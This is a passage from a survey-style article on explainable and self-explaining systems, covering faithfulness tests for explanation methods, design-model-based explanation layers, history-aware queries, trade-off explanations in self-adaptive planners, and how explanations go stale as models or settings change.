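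Blurred or blanked-out images are also unlike anything the network saw in training, which is the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited. One alternative is to remove the supposedly important features from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it requires access to the training process, and the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Another is to build a task with a known answer, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. This gives the clearest results, but an explanation method that works on artificial pairs of pictures may not work on scans of real patients.

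*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic catalogue of tests for explanations, lists the randomisation test under "fidelity" and cites its critics. Another recent paper, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a particular task.

The tests still conflict. *qZACH-ViT* reports that two of the methods it compared scored very well on tests that alter the input, but that by some measures their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised. It advises treating the good scores with caution. Four years earlier, Binder and colleagues had found much the same conflict but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the randomisation test was the one to doubt.

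## Designs for systems that explain themselves, 2018 to 2022

The disputes over faithfulness arose because nobody writes down how a trained network is supposed to reach its outputs. But engineers who build a factory robot or a traffic controller normally specify and model how it should work before the software exists. From 2018, several groups of software engineers proposed using these specifications and models to explain a system while it runs, even if it contains no trained model. Most of the designs were proposals with a worked example or a simulation, and they differ in where they get the information for an explanation.

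### Keeping the design model

In *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems* (2018), Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues describe a robot that builds gearboxes alongside a human worker. Its software calculates safety zones around the robot's two arms, sensors track the worker's posture, and the arms stop if the worker enters a zone. A monitor displays the zones, so the worker can see part of what the software is calculating, but the system cannot explain why an arm has stopped.

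Engineers usually start a design with requirements in ordinary language, turn these into a formal specification, and derive an executable model that they can test and use in proofs. They then produce the implementation and discard the model. Drechsler and colleagues propose keeping a simplified version of the model, called $M_0$, inside the running system, because the full model with its proofs would be too large.

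A self-explanation layer uses $M_0$ to follow the system as a series of events, each an action at a particular time. For instance, it records that "the motor turns forward at high speed" instead of the exact value of every signal to the motor. For each event, the layer stores links to the earlier events that triggered it and to the part of the specification that requires it. In the factory, a chain of links might lead from the stopped arm to the worker's hand entering the zone, and from there to the requirement that the arms never hit a person.

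The layer has limited memory, so it has to delete old links. It can still identify the state that led to an action, but no longer how the system got into that state. If a fault two days ago put the robot into a slow mode, the worker might learn that the robot is slow because of the mode, but not what caused the mode.

Engineers can check automatically, before they release the system, whether every observable action has an explanation. Nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for a heat map. But the guarantee depends on $M_0$ matching the machine. If a programmer changes the stopping distance in the code but forgets to update the model, the layer will give a wrong reason with no sign of an error. Drechsler and colleagues insist that the model and the machine be consistent, but their paper only sketches how to achieve this.

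A model that stays in the system can also help prove the system safe after installation, which may matter more to a manufacturer. A smart-home controller can have so many configurations that engineers cannot prove it safe in all of them before release. Once it is installed, its configuration rarely changes, so the controller can finish the proof for that one case. In an example with one light sensor and one light controller, fixing the configuration reduced the number of possible states from $2^{33}$ to $2^9$. In further experiments on a realistic embedded device, properties that had been too hard to prove in general took from under a second to seven minutes to prove.

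Fey and Drechsler (2019) formally defined the idea of a self-explaining system in *Self-Explaining Digital Systems* and showed how to implement and verify it. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022) extended the idea to systems made up of other systems in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) continue this work in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* by generating explanations when a system's behaviour differs from what its designers expected.

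### The 2019 seminar and rules with expected effects

From 6 to 11 January 2019, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, for a seminar on explaining the software of cyber-physical systems. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019) edited the seminar's report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*.

*Explainable Self-Learning Self-Adaptive Systems* (Klös, 2019) concerns software that changes its own rules for adapting. An ordinary adaptation rule has a condition and an action, such as adding a server when an online shop becomes slow. Klös adds an expected effect and a time limit. For example, pages might be expected to load within one second, five minutes after the new server starts. Each time the system applies a rule, it records the unmet goal, the circumstances, the rule, and the expected and actual effects. An operator can therefore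 find out why the system added a server and whether it helped.

The system uses the same records to improve its rules. Suppose a rule for adding a server works during the day but not at night, when a backup slows down the database. The system can replace it with separate rules for day and night. If no rule covers a situation, the system looks for a new one by simulating itself and its surroundings.

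Learned rules raise further questions, such as why the system needed to learn and what it assumed. To answer them, Klös has the system store an explanation object with each learned rule, containing the original rule, if there was one, the new rule, and the evaluation that led to the change. For rules learned through simulation, the system also saves the simulation models it used, because it keeps updating them and they may have changed by the time someone asks. Klös considered these objects clear enough for engineers who build such systems, but left explanations for other people to future work.

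### Monitor, analyse, build, explain

Later in 2019, Blumreiter and seven colleagues, including Greenyer and Klös, published a more general design called MAB-EX. It adapts the MAPE-K loop of self-adaptive systems, keeping monitoring and analysis but replacing planning and execution with building an explanation and delivering it. Engineers can add MAB-EX to any computing system, whether or not it adapts itself.

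The monitoring phase records sensor data and the controller's commands, and possibly the user's actions and the explanations already given to the user. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest that it could also check the user's face for signs of dissatisfaction with an explanation.

The analysis phase determines whether anyone needs an explanation. This is easy when a passenger asks a question, but perhaps a car should also announce unprompted that it is about to slow down because the road ahead is bad. The framework checks for unusual sensor readings, sudden changes in how the user interacts with the system, and contradictory commands that have no effect. These are rough clues, because a longtime owner may find hard braking in fog unremarkable and a new owner may be baffled by routine lane changes.

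In the build phase, the system consults an *explanation model*, which represents how events cause the system to react. It finds the current situation in this model and looks for events that could have led to it. The result is in an intermediate format that different recipients can share, and has not yet been put into a sentence.

The explain phase uses a second model, which describes the recipient's preferences, to turn this into something the recipient can use. An engineer might get a log file, a passenger a spoken sentence, and another car machine-readable data. Blumreiter and colleagues cite the Windows blue screen as a warning, because it gave ordinary users a list of memory locations as the explanation for a crash.

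A separate component, model learning, updates both models. It can adjust the recipient model if a passenger keeps asking for more detail, and it can add behaviour that the explanation model lacks. For example, if a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in a kind of extreme weather that its designers did not foresee, it cannot explain the manoeuvre until a learning algorithm or a human expert has added the case.

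This limitation is awkward because people are most likely to want an explanation when something unprecedented happens. Learning from observations also loses some of the advantage of starting from a specification. If the car brakes whenever the wipers are on, an algorithm may record the wipers as a cause of the braking, when both are responses to rain.

### A car that must stop on a clear road

Blumreiter and colleagues work through an example in which roadworks block one lane of a road. Cars approaching from either side register wirelessly with a controller, which signals each driver to pass or stop. One driver in the open lane can see nothing ahead, but the display shows a stop signal because a car, perhaps still out of sight, is already coming through the narrow section from the other side. An emergency vehicle behind that car has also registered and has priority.

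For this example, the monitoring phase needs only the car's lane and the controller's reply. The analysis phase treats a refusal to a car in the open lane as something to explain. The controller's rule for a car $c$ in that lane is

$$\text{stop} \iff (P \neq \varnothing) \lor (R \neq \varnothing \land c \notin R)$$

where $P$ is the set of cars now passing in the opposite direction and $R$ is the set of registered priority vehicles. Both brackets are true here, and either would be enough to stop the car.

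Changing one detail at a time, as Johnson's simulated fighter pilot did, would reveal no reason for stopping in this example, because the oncoming car and the emergency vehicle each require the driver to stop. If the display mentioned only the oncoming car, the driver would expect to go as soon as it had passed, and would then be puzzled again.

Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two ways of building the explanation. In the simpler one, an engineer draws a tree by hand. The root is the event "vehicle stops", and the branches are possible causes, which become more detailed further down. Each node has a sentence for the driver and a condition that the system can check, such as whether $P$ is empty. The system then collects the sentences from the nodes whose conditions are true. Some of the group had already used such trees to explain autonomous underwater vehicles to their operators. Because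 a tree only reads the system's variables, engineers can add one to a finished product with little or no change to the product, and they can control how much the tree reveals.

A tree can give only the causes that somebody thought of. For example, the controller might stop a car in fairness to others that have waited longer. If nobody has added a branch for fairness, the tree cannot explain the stop, and it could mislead the driver by giving another cause whose condition happens to be true at that moment. The tree also checks only particular states, current or past, so it cannot answer questions about a sequence of events, such as whether the controller has been favouring the other side, or about the future, such as "When can I go?"

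The alternative is to describe the controller's behaviour in short scenarios that a computer can execute. Each scenario specifies what must, may or must not happen after some event. For instance:

- When a car approaches the obstacle, it must register with the controller.
- When a car registers, the controller allows it to enter, unless a refusal interrupts this scenario.
- When a car registers while others are passing in the opposite direction, the controller must refuse.
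- When a car registers while a priority vehicle is on the list and the car is not a priority vehicle itself, the controller must refuse.

The engineer attaches a plain-language reason to each action. When the driver's car registers, the last three scenarios all become active, and the conditions for both refusals hold. The system combines the reasons for the refusals and tells the driver that cars are passing in the opposite direction and that a priority vehicle has registered.

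The driver can then ask why there is a priority vehicle on the list. The system searches its past states for the event that put the vehicle there, and finds that it had registered earlier and was an emergency vehicle. A second WHY in MYCIN worked similarly, but moved up a tree of goals instead of back in time. The driver's system can also run the scenarios forwards to estimate when the driver may go, if other scenarios describe what the surrounding traffic is likely to do.

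Engineers could even use the scenarios as the controller's code. The explanation would then come from the same rules that stopped the car, which makes it much more likely to be faithful. But a person still writes the reason attached to each scenario, and a careless edit could leave a scenario with the wrong reason.

Blumreiter and colleagues leave open how scenarios could explain why something did not happen. The stopped car example avoids this problem because the refusal is an event that some scenarios require. If the controller never replied, the driver would have just as much reason to ask for an explanation, but there would be no event to trace.

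### Extracting the explanation model

Both methods require somebody to write an additional model and keep it up to date. To save work, Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, propose extracting this model from a specification that engineers already have. They start from a timed automaton, a diagram of a system's states and the transitions between them, with clocks to express time limits. Engineers use such diagrams to prove, for example, that a controller will never let two cars collide. Each transition can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the system can take that transition. The extracted model records each action's guard as the reason for that action.

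Their example is a car waiting to turn left at a crossing. Each car broadcasts a priority that grows the longer the car waits. If the turning car, whose own priority is $p_E$, receives a priority $p_c \geq p_E$ from another car, it gives up its attempt for now. The extracted reason is this inequality, which may satisfy an engineer, but a passenger would need something like "another car has been waiting at least as long".

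Schwammberger and Klös therefore add several steps after extraction. They first remove parts of the model that are irrelevant to the question, then details that mean nothing to the intended audience. Next they add information that the specification lacks. For example, an automaton might contain only the condition that a variable must stay below some constant, and not the traffic rule behind it. A human expert has to supply this reason unless a formal version of the traffic rules is available. Swartout dealt with the same gap in XPLAIN by recording the reasons while the computer wrote the program. Schwammberger and Klös have to recover them afterwards, so they expect this step to be only partly automatic when it involves an expert. Finally, the running system can adjust the model to individual users.

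### Homes where devices come and go

Nobody has a model of a whole smart home, as a manufacturer might of a car, because residents buy a heater from one company and blinds from another, and replace them whenever they like. *A Decentralized Approach to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence for Autonomic Systems* (Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2020) therefore distributes the work of explaining. Local components explain particular parts of the home, and a central coordinator combines their information. The explanatory functions can change when residents add or remove a device.

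The process starts when what a resident observes conflicts with what they expected. The home's automatic management may have failed to solve a problem or solved it in a surprising way. The system tries to resolve the conflict in logical steps that the resident can follow, as in a conversation between two people who disagree.

Suppose the bedroom is at 16 degrees although the resident set the thermostat to 20. The coordinator would pass this conflict to the heater's component, which might report that the heater is off because the window is open. The next step is the window's component, which opened the window because the air was stale. Each component needs only the information for its own part of the explanation. If the resident objects that the air must be fresh by now, there is a new conflict to resolve.

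This partly addresses the problem of new services that Bencomo and colleagues left open in 2012, since a new device could bring its own explanatory component. But the components must describe shared facts in the same terms, or the heater's "window open" may not match the window's "ventilation active". Blumreiter and colleagues list common terminology among the unsolved problems for cooperating systems. They also point out that industrial machines last a long time, so new systems will have to work with old ones that cannot explain themselves. A separate explainer would have to infer the reasons for the old systems' behaviour from outside.

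### Asking the system about its past

Some questions about a self-adaptive system can only be answered from a record of its history. In *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (2020), Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez, Bencomo and colleagues store this history in a temporal graph database that people can search. At each time step, the database records the system's measurements, its estimates of how well it is meeting its goals, the options it considered and the one it chose, with links between them. Ordinary logs are mostly text, and a chart of measurements does not show how they relate to decisions.

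They distinguish four levels of ambition in using a system's history. At the first, people search the history after the system has stopped or crashed, as accident investigators do with a flight recorder. At the second, they can search it while the system runs. At the third, a person or another program can use what they learn from it to steer the system. At the fourth, the system can use its own history to make decisions.

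The test case is a simulated network that protects data by copying it between servers. At each step, the network chooses between two layouts. A minimum spanning tree has just enough links to connect all the servers and saves energy, while a redundant layout has spare links and is more reliable. The network cannot observe reliability directly, so it estimates it from measurements such as the number of active connections. It also plans ahead, so it may choose a layout that does worse in the short term but better later. An operator who sees reliability fall after a decision could easily mistake the drop for a fault.

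To reassure the operator, the group wrote a query that finds earlier cases in which a seemingly bad decision turned out well. If $S(t)$ is the estimated level of reliability at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the required level, the query looks for steps where

$$S(t) < \alpha, \qquad S(t+1) < S(t), \qquad S(t+j+1) > S(t) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, n$$

The query matches cases where reliability is already too low, falls further at the next step, and then stays above its starting value for at least one step. It found 29 such cases in a run of 2,000 steps. At step 719, for example, estimated reliability was 0.852. It fell to 0.841 and then rose to 0.935, above the required 0.9.

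These examples are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. The query returns only successes, so an operator who sees all 29 still doesn't know how often reliability fell and failed to recover. The results also don't show whether the decision caused the recovery. In the case at step 719, the network used the less reliable layout throughout, so the improvement did not come from spare links. A fluctuating estimate will often rise after an unusually low value, whatever the system does. A better answer would include the failures and compare both layouts under similar conditions. The database contains the data needed to include the failures, but retrieving it requires a different query.

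Searching the history also takes time. The simulation took 37.5 minutes on its own and 43.5 minutes when the query searched the whole history after every step. Marking interesting moments as they happened reduced this to 38.4 minutes, an overhead of 2–3%, but somebody has to decide in advance which moments are interesting. For very long runs, the group considers keeping only recent steps or a sample of them, which would bring back Drechsler and colleagues' problem of missing causes.

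In 2022, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues moved on to the third level in *History-Aware Explanations* by adding controls. The simulated network now balanced cost, reliability and performance, and its initial priorities favoured the spanning tree. From step 324 the network lost many data packets and reliability stayed mostly below the required 0.9, but the system kept the spanning tree because its priorities still favoured it. A developer who could see this history on a screen gave reliability a higher priority at step 646. Average reliability then rose above the requirement, while cost and performance got slightly worse but stayed within their limits.

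The system was doing what people had asked for, under conditions in which they no longer wanted it, so a better explanation of its algorithm would not have revealed a fault. The history helped the developer see what had gone wrong, but not judge how much to raise the priority.

### Explaining a trade-off between goals

*Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) is about priorities of this kind. Many self-adaptive systems choose a plan by scoring each option on every goal, multiplying each score by a weight, and adding up the results. People set the weights, often with little idea of how they will affect what the system does.

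Wohlrab and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can take either of two routes to its destination. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of private rooms.

| Route | Distance | Collision cost | Intrusion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through locations 2 and 3 | 3.41 | 1 | 3 |
| Through location 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each score is 1 minus the route's cost divided by the highest cost of either route. With weights $w_t$ for time, $w_c$ for collisions and $w_i$ for intrusion, the totals are

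$$u_{2,3} = 0.147\,w_t + 0.5\,w_c, \qquad u_4 = w_i$$

If all three weights are equal, the route through location 4 wins by 0.333 to 0.215. This may surprise someone who has just told the robot that everything matters equally, because that route is longer and has the higher collision cost. It wins because it gets a full point for avoiding intrusion, while the other route gets only half a point for collisions and very little for time, since it is only slightly shorter. If time and collisions keep equal weights, the robot switches to the other route when the weight for intrusion drops below about 0.24.

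Nobody could do this by hand for a larger map, so Wohlrab and colleagues run the planner repeatedly with different weights and analyse the resulting plans statistically. On a map with 69 locations, 215 plans fell into four groups, which the researchers labelled collision-avoidant, intrusion-avoidant, fast and balanced. The groups differed at a few key points. From one location, intrusion-avoidant plans tended to continue to a public place and collision-avoidant plans to a private one, while fast and balanced plans usually bypassed it.

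They then fit a decision tree that predicts a particular decision from the weights. This is a surrogate model, as in XAI, except that it imitates a planner and not a neural network. Their second test system, a simulated group of drones, has to find targets without being shot down. Flying low helps with finding targets but is more dangerous. At one point in the mission, the tree gives these thresholds:

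| Weight on avoiding destruction | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.82 | Descend two levels |
| 0.82 to 0.91 | Stay at the same height |
| 0.91 or more | Climb one level |

An operator who raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, hoping for more caution, will therefore get the same decision at this point. The operator could not learn this from the record of a single flight.

The sizes of the groups are less informative. The analysis put 81.5% of the drone plans in a "risk-taker" group because the researchers spread the weights evenly between 0 and 1, and about 82% of that range lies below the first threshold. The percentage therefore does not show that the drones usually take risks.

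For the robot, generating the plans and plotting the results took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. Wohlrab and colleagues intend people to use the method beforehand, to learn what their weights imply, rather than run it continuously. They acknowledge that the plots take expertise to read. The method explains the range of plans a system could choose from, so it would not much help someone who wants to know why the robot just turned left.

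### When the planner relies on a learned model

These designs work best if people can read the rules or calculations behind a decision. By 2022, more self-adaptive systems were using machine learning to choose their adaptations. A robot might use a neural network to predict whether it will finish a task safely at its current speed, and slow down if that looks unlikely. A chain of causes could then trace the slower speed to the prediction, but not show how the network made that prediction. Drechsler and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, noting that engineers do not derive a network's weights from a specification, so there is no design model to keep.

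In *XSA*, short for "explainable self-adaptation", Camilli and Mirandola (2022) were concerned that developers of self-adaptive systems often cannot trace an unsuccessful adaptation to a cause they understand, because the learned model is opaque and its environment is uncertain. Using a robotics example, they demonstrated an automated process that produces readable explanations for both successful and unsuccessful adaptations in critical situations.

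Including the unsuccessful ones makes the task harder. If the robot slows down and still fails, the network may have made a bad prediction, perhaps because it had never seen a floor that slippery. Or the prediction may have been reasonable and the failure bad luck. A feature attribution could show that the prediction depended mainly on the robot's speed, but it would not distinguish between these possibilities. To tell them apart, a developer also needs a record of the predicted and actual outcomes, much like the one Klös had proposed keeping for every adaptation rule.

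## How explaining a self-adapting system differs from explaining one model

Many self-adaptive systems now contain trained models. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviewed 109 studies that combined machine learning with the MAPE-K loop, and distinguished two problems. The *adaptation problem* is how to change the system so that it keeps meeting its goals. The *learning problem* is a smaller task within it, such as predicting how busy a cloud service will be. Methods like SHAP can help explain the solution to the learning problem, but they leave much of the adaptation problem unexplained.

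### A web service with two options

Suppose a news site can handle 1,000 requests a second. A trained model forecasts the load ten minutes ahead. When the forecast exceeds 1,000, the managing software either rents another server or drops content, which means leaving out videos and large pictures. It estimates the page delay and the cost of each option, and chooses the one with the lower total:

$$\text{total} = w \times \text{delay} + \text{cost}$$

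The operator sets the weight $w$, which is the amount of cost worth paying to avoid one second of delay.

| | Delay | Cost | Total at $w = 20$ | Total at $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | 0.4 s | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Drop content | 0.7 s | 2 | 16 | 9 |

The software therefore adds a server at $w = 20$ and drops content at $w = 10$. The totals are equal when $0.4w + 6 = 0.7w + 2$, so the choice changes at $w \approx 13.3$.

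At 8 pm on Monday, with $w = 20$, the forecast is 1,200 requests a second and the software adds a server. The operator wants to know why. An analyst runs SHAP on the forecaster. The average forecast is 600 requests a second, and SHAP attributes 350 of the other 600 to traffic in the past half hour, 150 to the time of day, and 100 to a news alert the site has just sent.

The attribution explains the forecast, and so why the software had to act. However faithful it is, it doesn't explain why the software chose this action. Its values would be exactly the same if the software had dropped content, because $w$, the delays and the costs are not inputs to the forecaster.

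The analyst could also apply SHAP to the choice by treating the difference between the two options' totals as the model. Adding a server scores $0.3w - 4$ points more than dropping content, which is 2 at $w = 20$ and $-1$ at $w = 10$. With $w = 10$ as the reference, SHAP correctly attributes all 3 points of the change to $w$. But the analyst needs the list of options, the formula and the setting to do this, and with those can tell the operator directly that the software would have dropped content if $w$ had been below 13.3.

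The choice depends on a priority that a person set, so the operator may ask a contrastive question, such as "Why didn't it just drop the videos?" *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) answers such questions by changing the planning problem to make the planner produce the plan the user expected, and then comparing the two plans. For the news site, the comparison would be that dropping the videos saves 4 in cost but adds 0.3 seconds of delay, which counts as 6 at $w = 20$. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) uses a template to put such comparisons into sentences.

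The operator can accept this arithmetic and still decide that 20 was the wrong weight. A credit model normally has no such setting. Its developers' priorities influenced its training, for example through the penalty for approving a bad loan, but they are no longer a separate number anyone can look up when the model scores an applicant.

### Explaining Monday's choice on Tuesday

On Tuesday morning, the operator sees the bill and lowers $w$ to 10. A colleague then asks why the site rented a server on Monday. If the explanation tool reads the current settings, it gets a total of 10 for adding a server and 9 for dropping content. By this calculation, the software should have dropped content, so the colleague may start looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

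A smaller change could cause an error that nobody notices. If the operator lowers $w$ only to 15, the totals are 12 and 12.5. The tool correctly shows that adding a server was the better option, but it makes the choice look closer than it was. Its totals imply that lowering $w$ by about a tenth would have changed the outcome, when on Monday it would have taken a reduction of a third.

Self-adaptive systems often keep models of themselves while they run. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) notes that these models typically represent only the current state. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues add that some systems compress their history so much that a user can no longer see the basis for a decision. For example, if a news site's traffic forecaster keeps only a running average, nobody can recover the individual measurements later.

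Leue and colleagues distinguish the explaining system $S_E$ from the explained system $S_X$, each with its own context ($C_E$ and $C_X$). Here $S_X$ is the managing software, and $C_X$ is Monday evening, when $w$ was 20. $S_E$ is the explanation tool, and $C_E$ is Tuesday, when $w$ is 10. The tool's error was to use the value of $w$ from $C_E$ instead of the one from $C_X$.

Building the tool into the managing software would make the system self-explainable, since $S_E = S_X$, but it would not correct the mistake, because the same software has a different setting on Tuesday. Leue and colleagues suggest calling a self-explainable system "live" if its two contexts are also identical. In all other cases, the explainer needs a record from the time of the event. For Monday's choice, six numbers are enough: the forecast, two delays, two costs and $w$. If the software can change its own formula,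 the record must also include the version that was running.

### Patterns, delays and outside causes

The operator may be more interested in the whole evening than in one choice. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) describes the managed system as a program that stays fixed until an adaptation turns it into a different fixed program. Suppose the site adds a server at 8:00, releases it at 8:30 when the forecast falls to 990, adds one again at 8:40 when the forecast reaches 1,010, and so on until midnight. Every step follows the rules, yet the site repeatedly incurs the overhead of starting a server. An explanation of any single step would be correct but would not reveal the cause, which is that the software adds and releases servers at the same threshold, with no margin in between.

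*From a Series of Unfortunate Events to Global Explainability* addresses such patterns by summarising a system's behaviour as a diagram of events over time, and tests this approach on a mobile communications system. A diagram of the news site's evening would clearly show the repeated switching.

Beyer and colleagues' definition requires an explanation of behaviour to include the important features, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped the behaviour. Only 24 of their 105 studies met the definition. They did not count any of the methods based on LIME or SHAP as self-explaining, because these only rank features. This exclusion is partly a matter of terminology, since a system can use an attribution as one part of a longer explanation.

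Delays can make cause and effect hard to match. If the software launches a new server at 8:00 and the server takes four minutes to start, pages may be slowest at 8:03. An operator comparing the two times could conclude that the new server made things worse. Cheng and colleagues use the term *settling time* for the time between detecting that an adaptation is needed and reaching the desired state. They point out that engineers have to measure it on the managed system, here by timing pages, because the managing software's log may record only when it issued the command. Cyber-physical systems also have physical delays, such as the hour a heater might take to warm a room.

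Some causes are outside the system. The load might have risen because a rival site crashed and its readers came over, which would not appear in the news site's records. Leue and colleagues think provably correct models of a system can be built, but acknowledge that models of its surroundings are always somewhat idealised. An explanation that refers to the weight $w$ can therefore be more certain than one that refers to the readers.

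### When nobody has asked

A self-adapting system, or its designers, must decide which events to explain without being asked, because users may not know that the system has adapted. A refused loan applicant knows there was a decision, but a reader who sees an article without pictures may not know that the site removed them, and so has no reason to ask.

MAB-EX looks for unusual readings and behaviour rather than explaining everything, which Beyer and colleagues warn may lead users to overlook the important parts. For the news site's operator, an explanation would be useful when the system responds differently to the same conditions. If a forecast of 1,200 led to a new server on Monday and to missing videos on Tuesday, the tool could report unprompted that the weight had changed in between.

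Sometimes the best time to explain an event is before it happens. In a scenario by Leue and colleagues, a passenger learns that roadworks are blocking her usual route before she would have noticed. The news site could also warn readers that videos will disappear at 8 pm. But an advance explanation depends on a forecast. If traffic falls at 7:55, the site will have explained a change that never happens. A bank avoids this problem when it explains a refusal it has already made.

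### Explaining to another machine

Beyer and colleagues report that Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022) formally define an explanation as an update to the recipient's knowledge, whether the recipient is a person or a machine. Structured, unambiguous data is more useful to a machine than a story or a heat map.

Alkhiyami and colleagues apply this idea to a wind park whose central control orders a turbine to run normally. The park's model of the turbine has three states: shut down, reduced speed and normal operation. The turbine's own model has more states and accounts for local conditions. In strong wind, the turbine adjusts its blades instead of running normally. This mismatch between expected and actual behaviour triggers an explanation.

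The algorithm uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The statements include both models $M$, the park's order and its expectation that the turbine will follow it (together $P$), and a list $L$ of the turbine's local conditions and rules. If they cannot all be true, the algorithm removes items from $L$ until

$$M \land P \land (L \setminus E) \ \text{ is satisfiable}$$

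where $E$ is the set of removed items. The turbine sends $E$ to the park as the explanation. In this example, $E$ contains one item, that the wind speed is above 100 metres per second. (The threshold is only illustrative, since real turbines typically shut down at about a quarter of that speed.)

Their second example shows that somebody still has to decide what counts as a reason. A traffic controller orders a car to proceed, but the car stops for a pedestrian. Removing either the pedestrian's presence or the rule that cars stop for pedestrians would resolve the conflict. The algorithm starts with the item that has the highest weight, so the engineer who sets the weights determines which reason the controller receives.

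Finding the explanation took 0.2 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states, but 72 seconds for one with 31 states and longer sequences of events. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to find explanations this way in real time. They plan to store explanations for expected problems in advance, which would not help with unexpected ones.

Beyer and colleagues suggest that a car could use explanations from a traffic system to correct its own model of causes and effects and choose better routes. Sharing explanations could also spread errors. If a wind turbine's wind sensor is broken, its wind park will receive an explanation that follows logically from the turbine's data but is false. People sometimes accept an AI's wrong advice because it comes with a persuasive explanation, and a machine that accepts every explanation without checking it would be even more vulnerable.

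### Questions about the future

Readers who miss the videos will probably want to know when to expect them back. An explanation model that can simulate ahead, as in the roadworks example, could estimate this, but only if the model is up to date. Schwammberger and Klös note that self-adaptation, learning and software updates can all make the model obsolete, and they leave techniques for updating it to future work.

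Hypothetical questions are also harder to answer for a self-adapting system than for a single model, which a bank can run again with different inputs. Suppose the news site's operator asks what would happen over the next month if $w$ were 10. It is easy to predict that the software would drop content at the next overload. After that, some readers might leave because the pages are slower and have no videos, which would reduce the load and prevent later overloads. Or readers might reload the page to look for the missing videos, which would increase the load. The answer depends on how readers behave, which the formula does not include.

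In *Explaining data-driven control in autonomous systems*, Zou, Perrusquia Guzman and Guo (2024) also argue that learned controllers do not simply map inputs to outputs, so explanations that only analyse that relationship lack depth.

Beyer and colleagues rank self-explainability from Level 0 to Level 5. A system at Level 5 can explain its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience. None of the working systems in their review exceeds Level 2, at which a system recognises for itself that some behaviour needs explaining and explains it.

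### Is it only a difference of degree?

Trained models also change and act over time. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) calls machine learning models "inherently dynamic objects" because companies typically retrain them after deployment. If a bank uses this month's model to explain last month's refusal, it makes the same mistake as the tool that used Tuesday's weight to explain Monday's server.

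There is good evidence that explanations of single models go out of date. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) trained a simple model continuously on changing artificial data and found that its SHAP values changed drastically. To imitate retraining, *ReasonX* (2026) trained a small decision tree on each half of an income dataset. Some of the rules for changing the first tree's outcome did not fully hold for the second.

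The damage can also be moderate. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on early transactions and a new one on each of four later periods. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features it ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. Explanations from an old detector were still substantially relevant to a new one, but consistently less faithful than fresh explanations. The gap did not grow from one period to the next. The types of transaction changed over time, but the relationship between their features and fraud did not detectably change. A change in that relationship might do more harm.

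*Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) describes a method for repairing outdated explanations. In one illustration, an initially valid counterfactual explanation was invalid by the time the model had learned from 1,700 new examples. The method regularly checks whether the current model still gives the promised outcome with a probability of at least 60%, and adjusts the counterfactual slightly if not. In tests on artificial data, about 99% of the repaired explanations that were still needed were valid at the end.

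Whether to repair an explanation depends on its purpose. An applicant who plans to reapply next month needs to know what the current model requires, but one contesting last month's refusal needs the original explanation, because the repaired one describes a model that did not make the decision.

So the objection is right that change alone does not separate the two kinds of system. The remedy is also the same, since a bank can save each version of its model along with each application, just as the news site can save its six numbers. The main difference is that a bank may retrain its model a few times a year, while a self-adaptive system may change itself several times an evening without anyone deciding that it should.

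The two kinds of system overlap most when the adaptation logic is learned. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) examines systems that learn how to adapt by trial and error. They learn while running because engineers cannot predict the effect of every adaptation in advance.

Suppose the news site's software chose by comparing estimates of each option's total instead of using the formula, and updated each estimate only after trying that option. While $w$ is 20, it learns totals of 14 for adding a server and 16 for dropping content. The operator then lowers $w$ to 10, which makes the true totals 10 and 9. The software keeps adding servers because 14 is still less than 16. Each new server brings the first estimate closer to 10, so adding servers looks even better. The software will not switch until it has tried dropping content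 often enough to correct the other estimate, and it may try that only as an occasional experiment.

An explanation tool that read $w = 10$ from the settings would be wrong here, even if the colleague asked immediately, because the software's current choice depends on a priority the operator has already abandoned. The tool needs the history of $w$ during learning. The learned policy makes this explanation harder, but the explanation still requires information about goals and past changes.

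The objection is weaker for replaying events. A bank can rerun a refused application with a different income, and nothing outside the model affects the answer. The news site can rerun Monday's choice from its six numbers, but it cannot know how readers would have reacted that evening to pages without videos, because they never saw them. It can only estimate their reaction with a model of the readers, which may be wrong.

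Whether an explanation must cover one model or a self-adapting system depends more on the question than on the type of machine. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its decisions affect the data for its next model. Someone who asks why the bank's lending has become more cautious over five years is asking about a system that changes in response to its own actions. A saved model and application can be enough to explain one refusal, but explaining the five-year trend would also require the bank's goals, a record of how its models changed, and some account of how borrowers responded.

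## What has been built and tested in vehicles, robots and adaptive software

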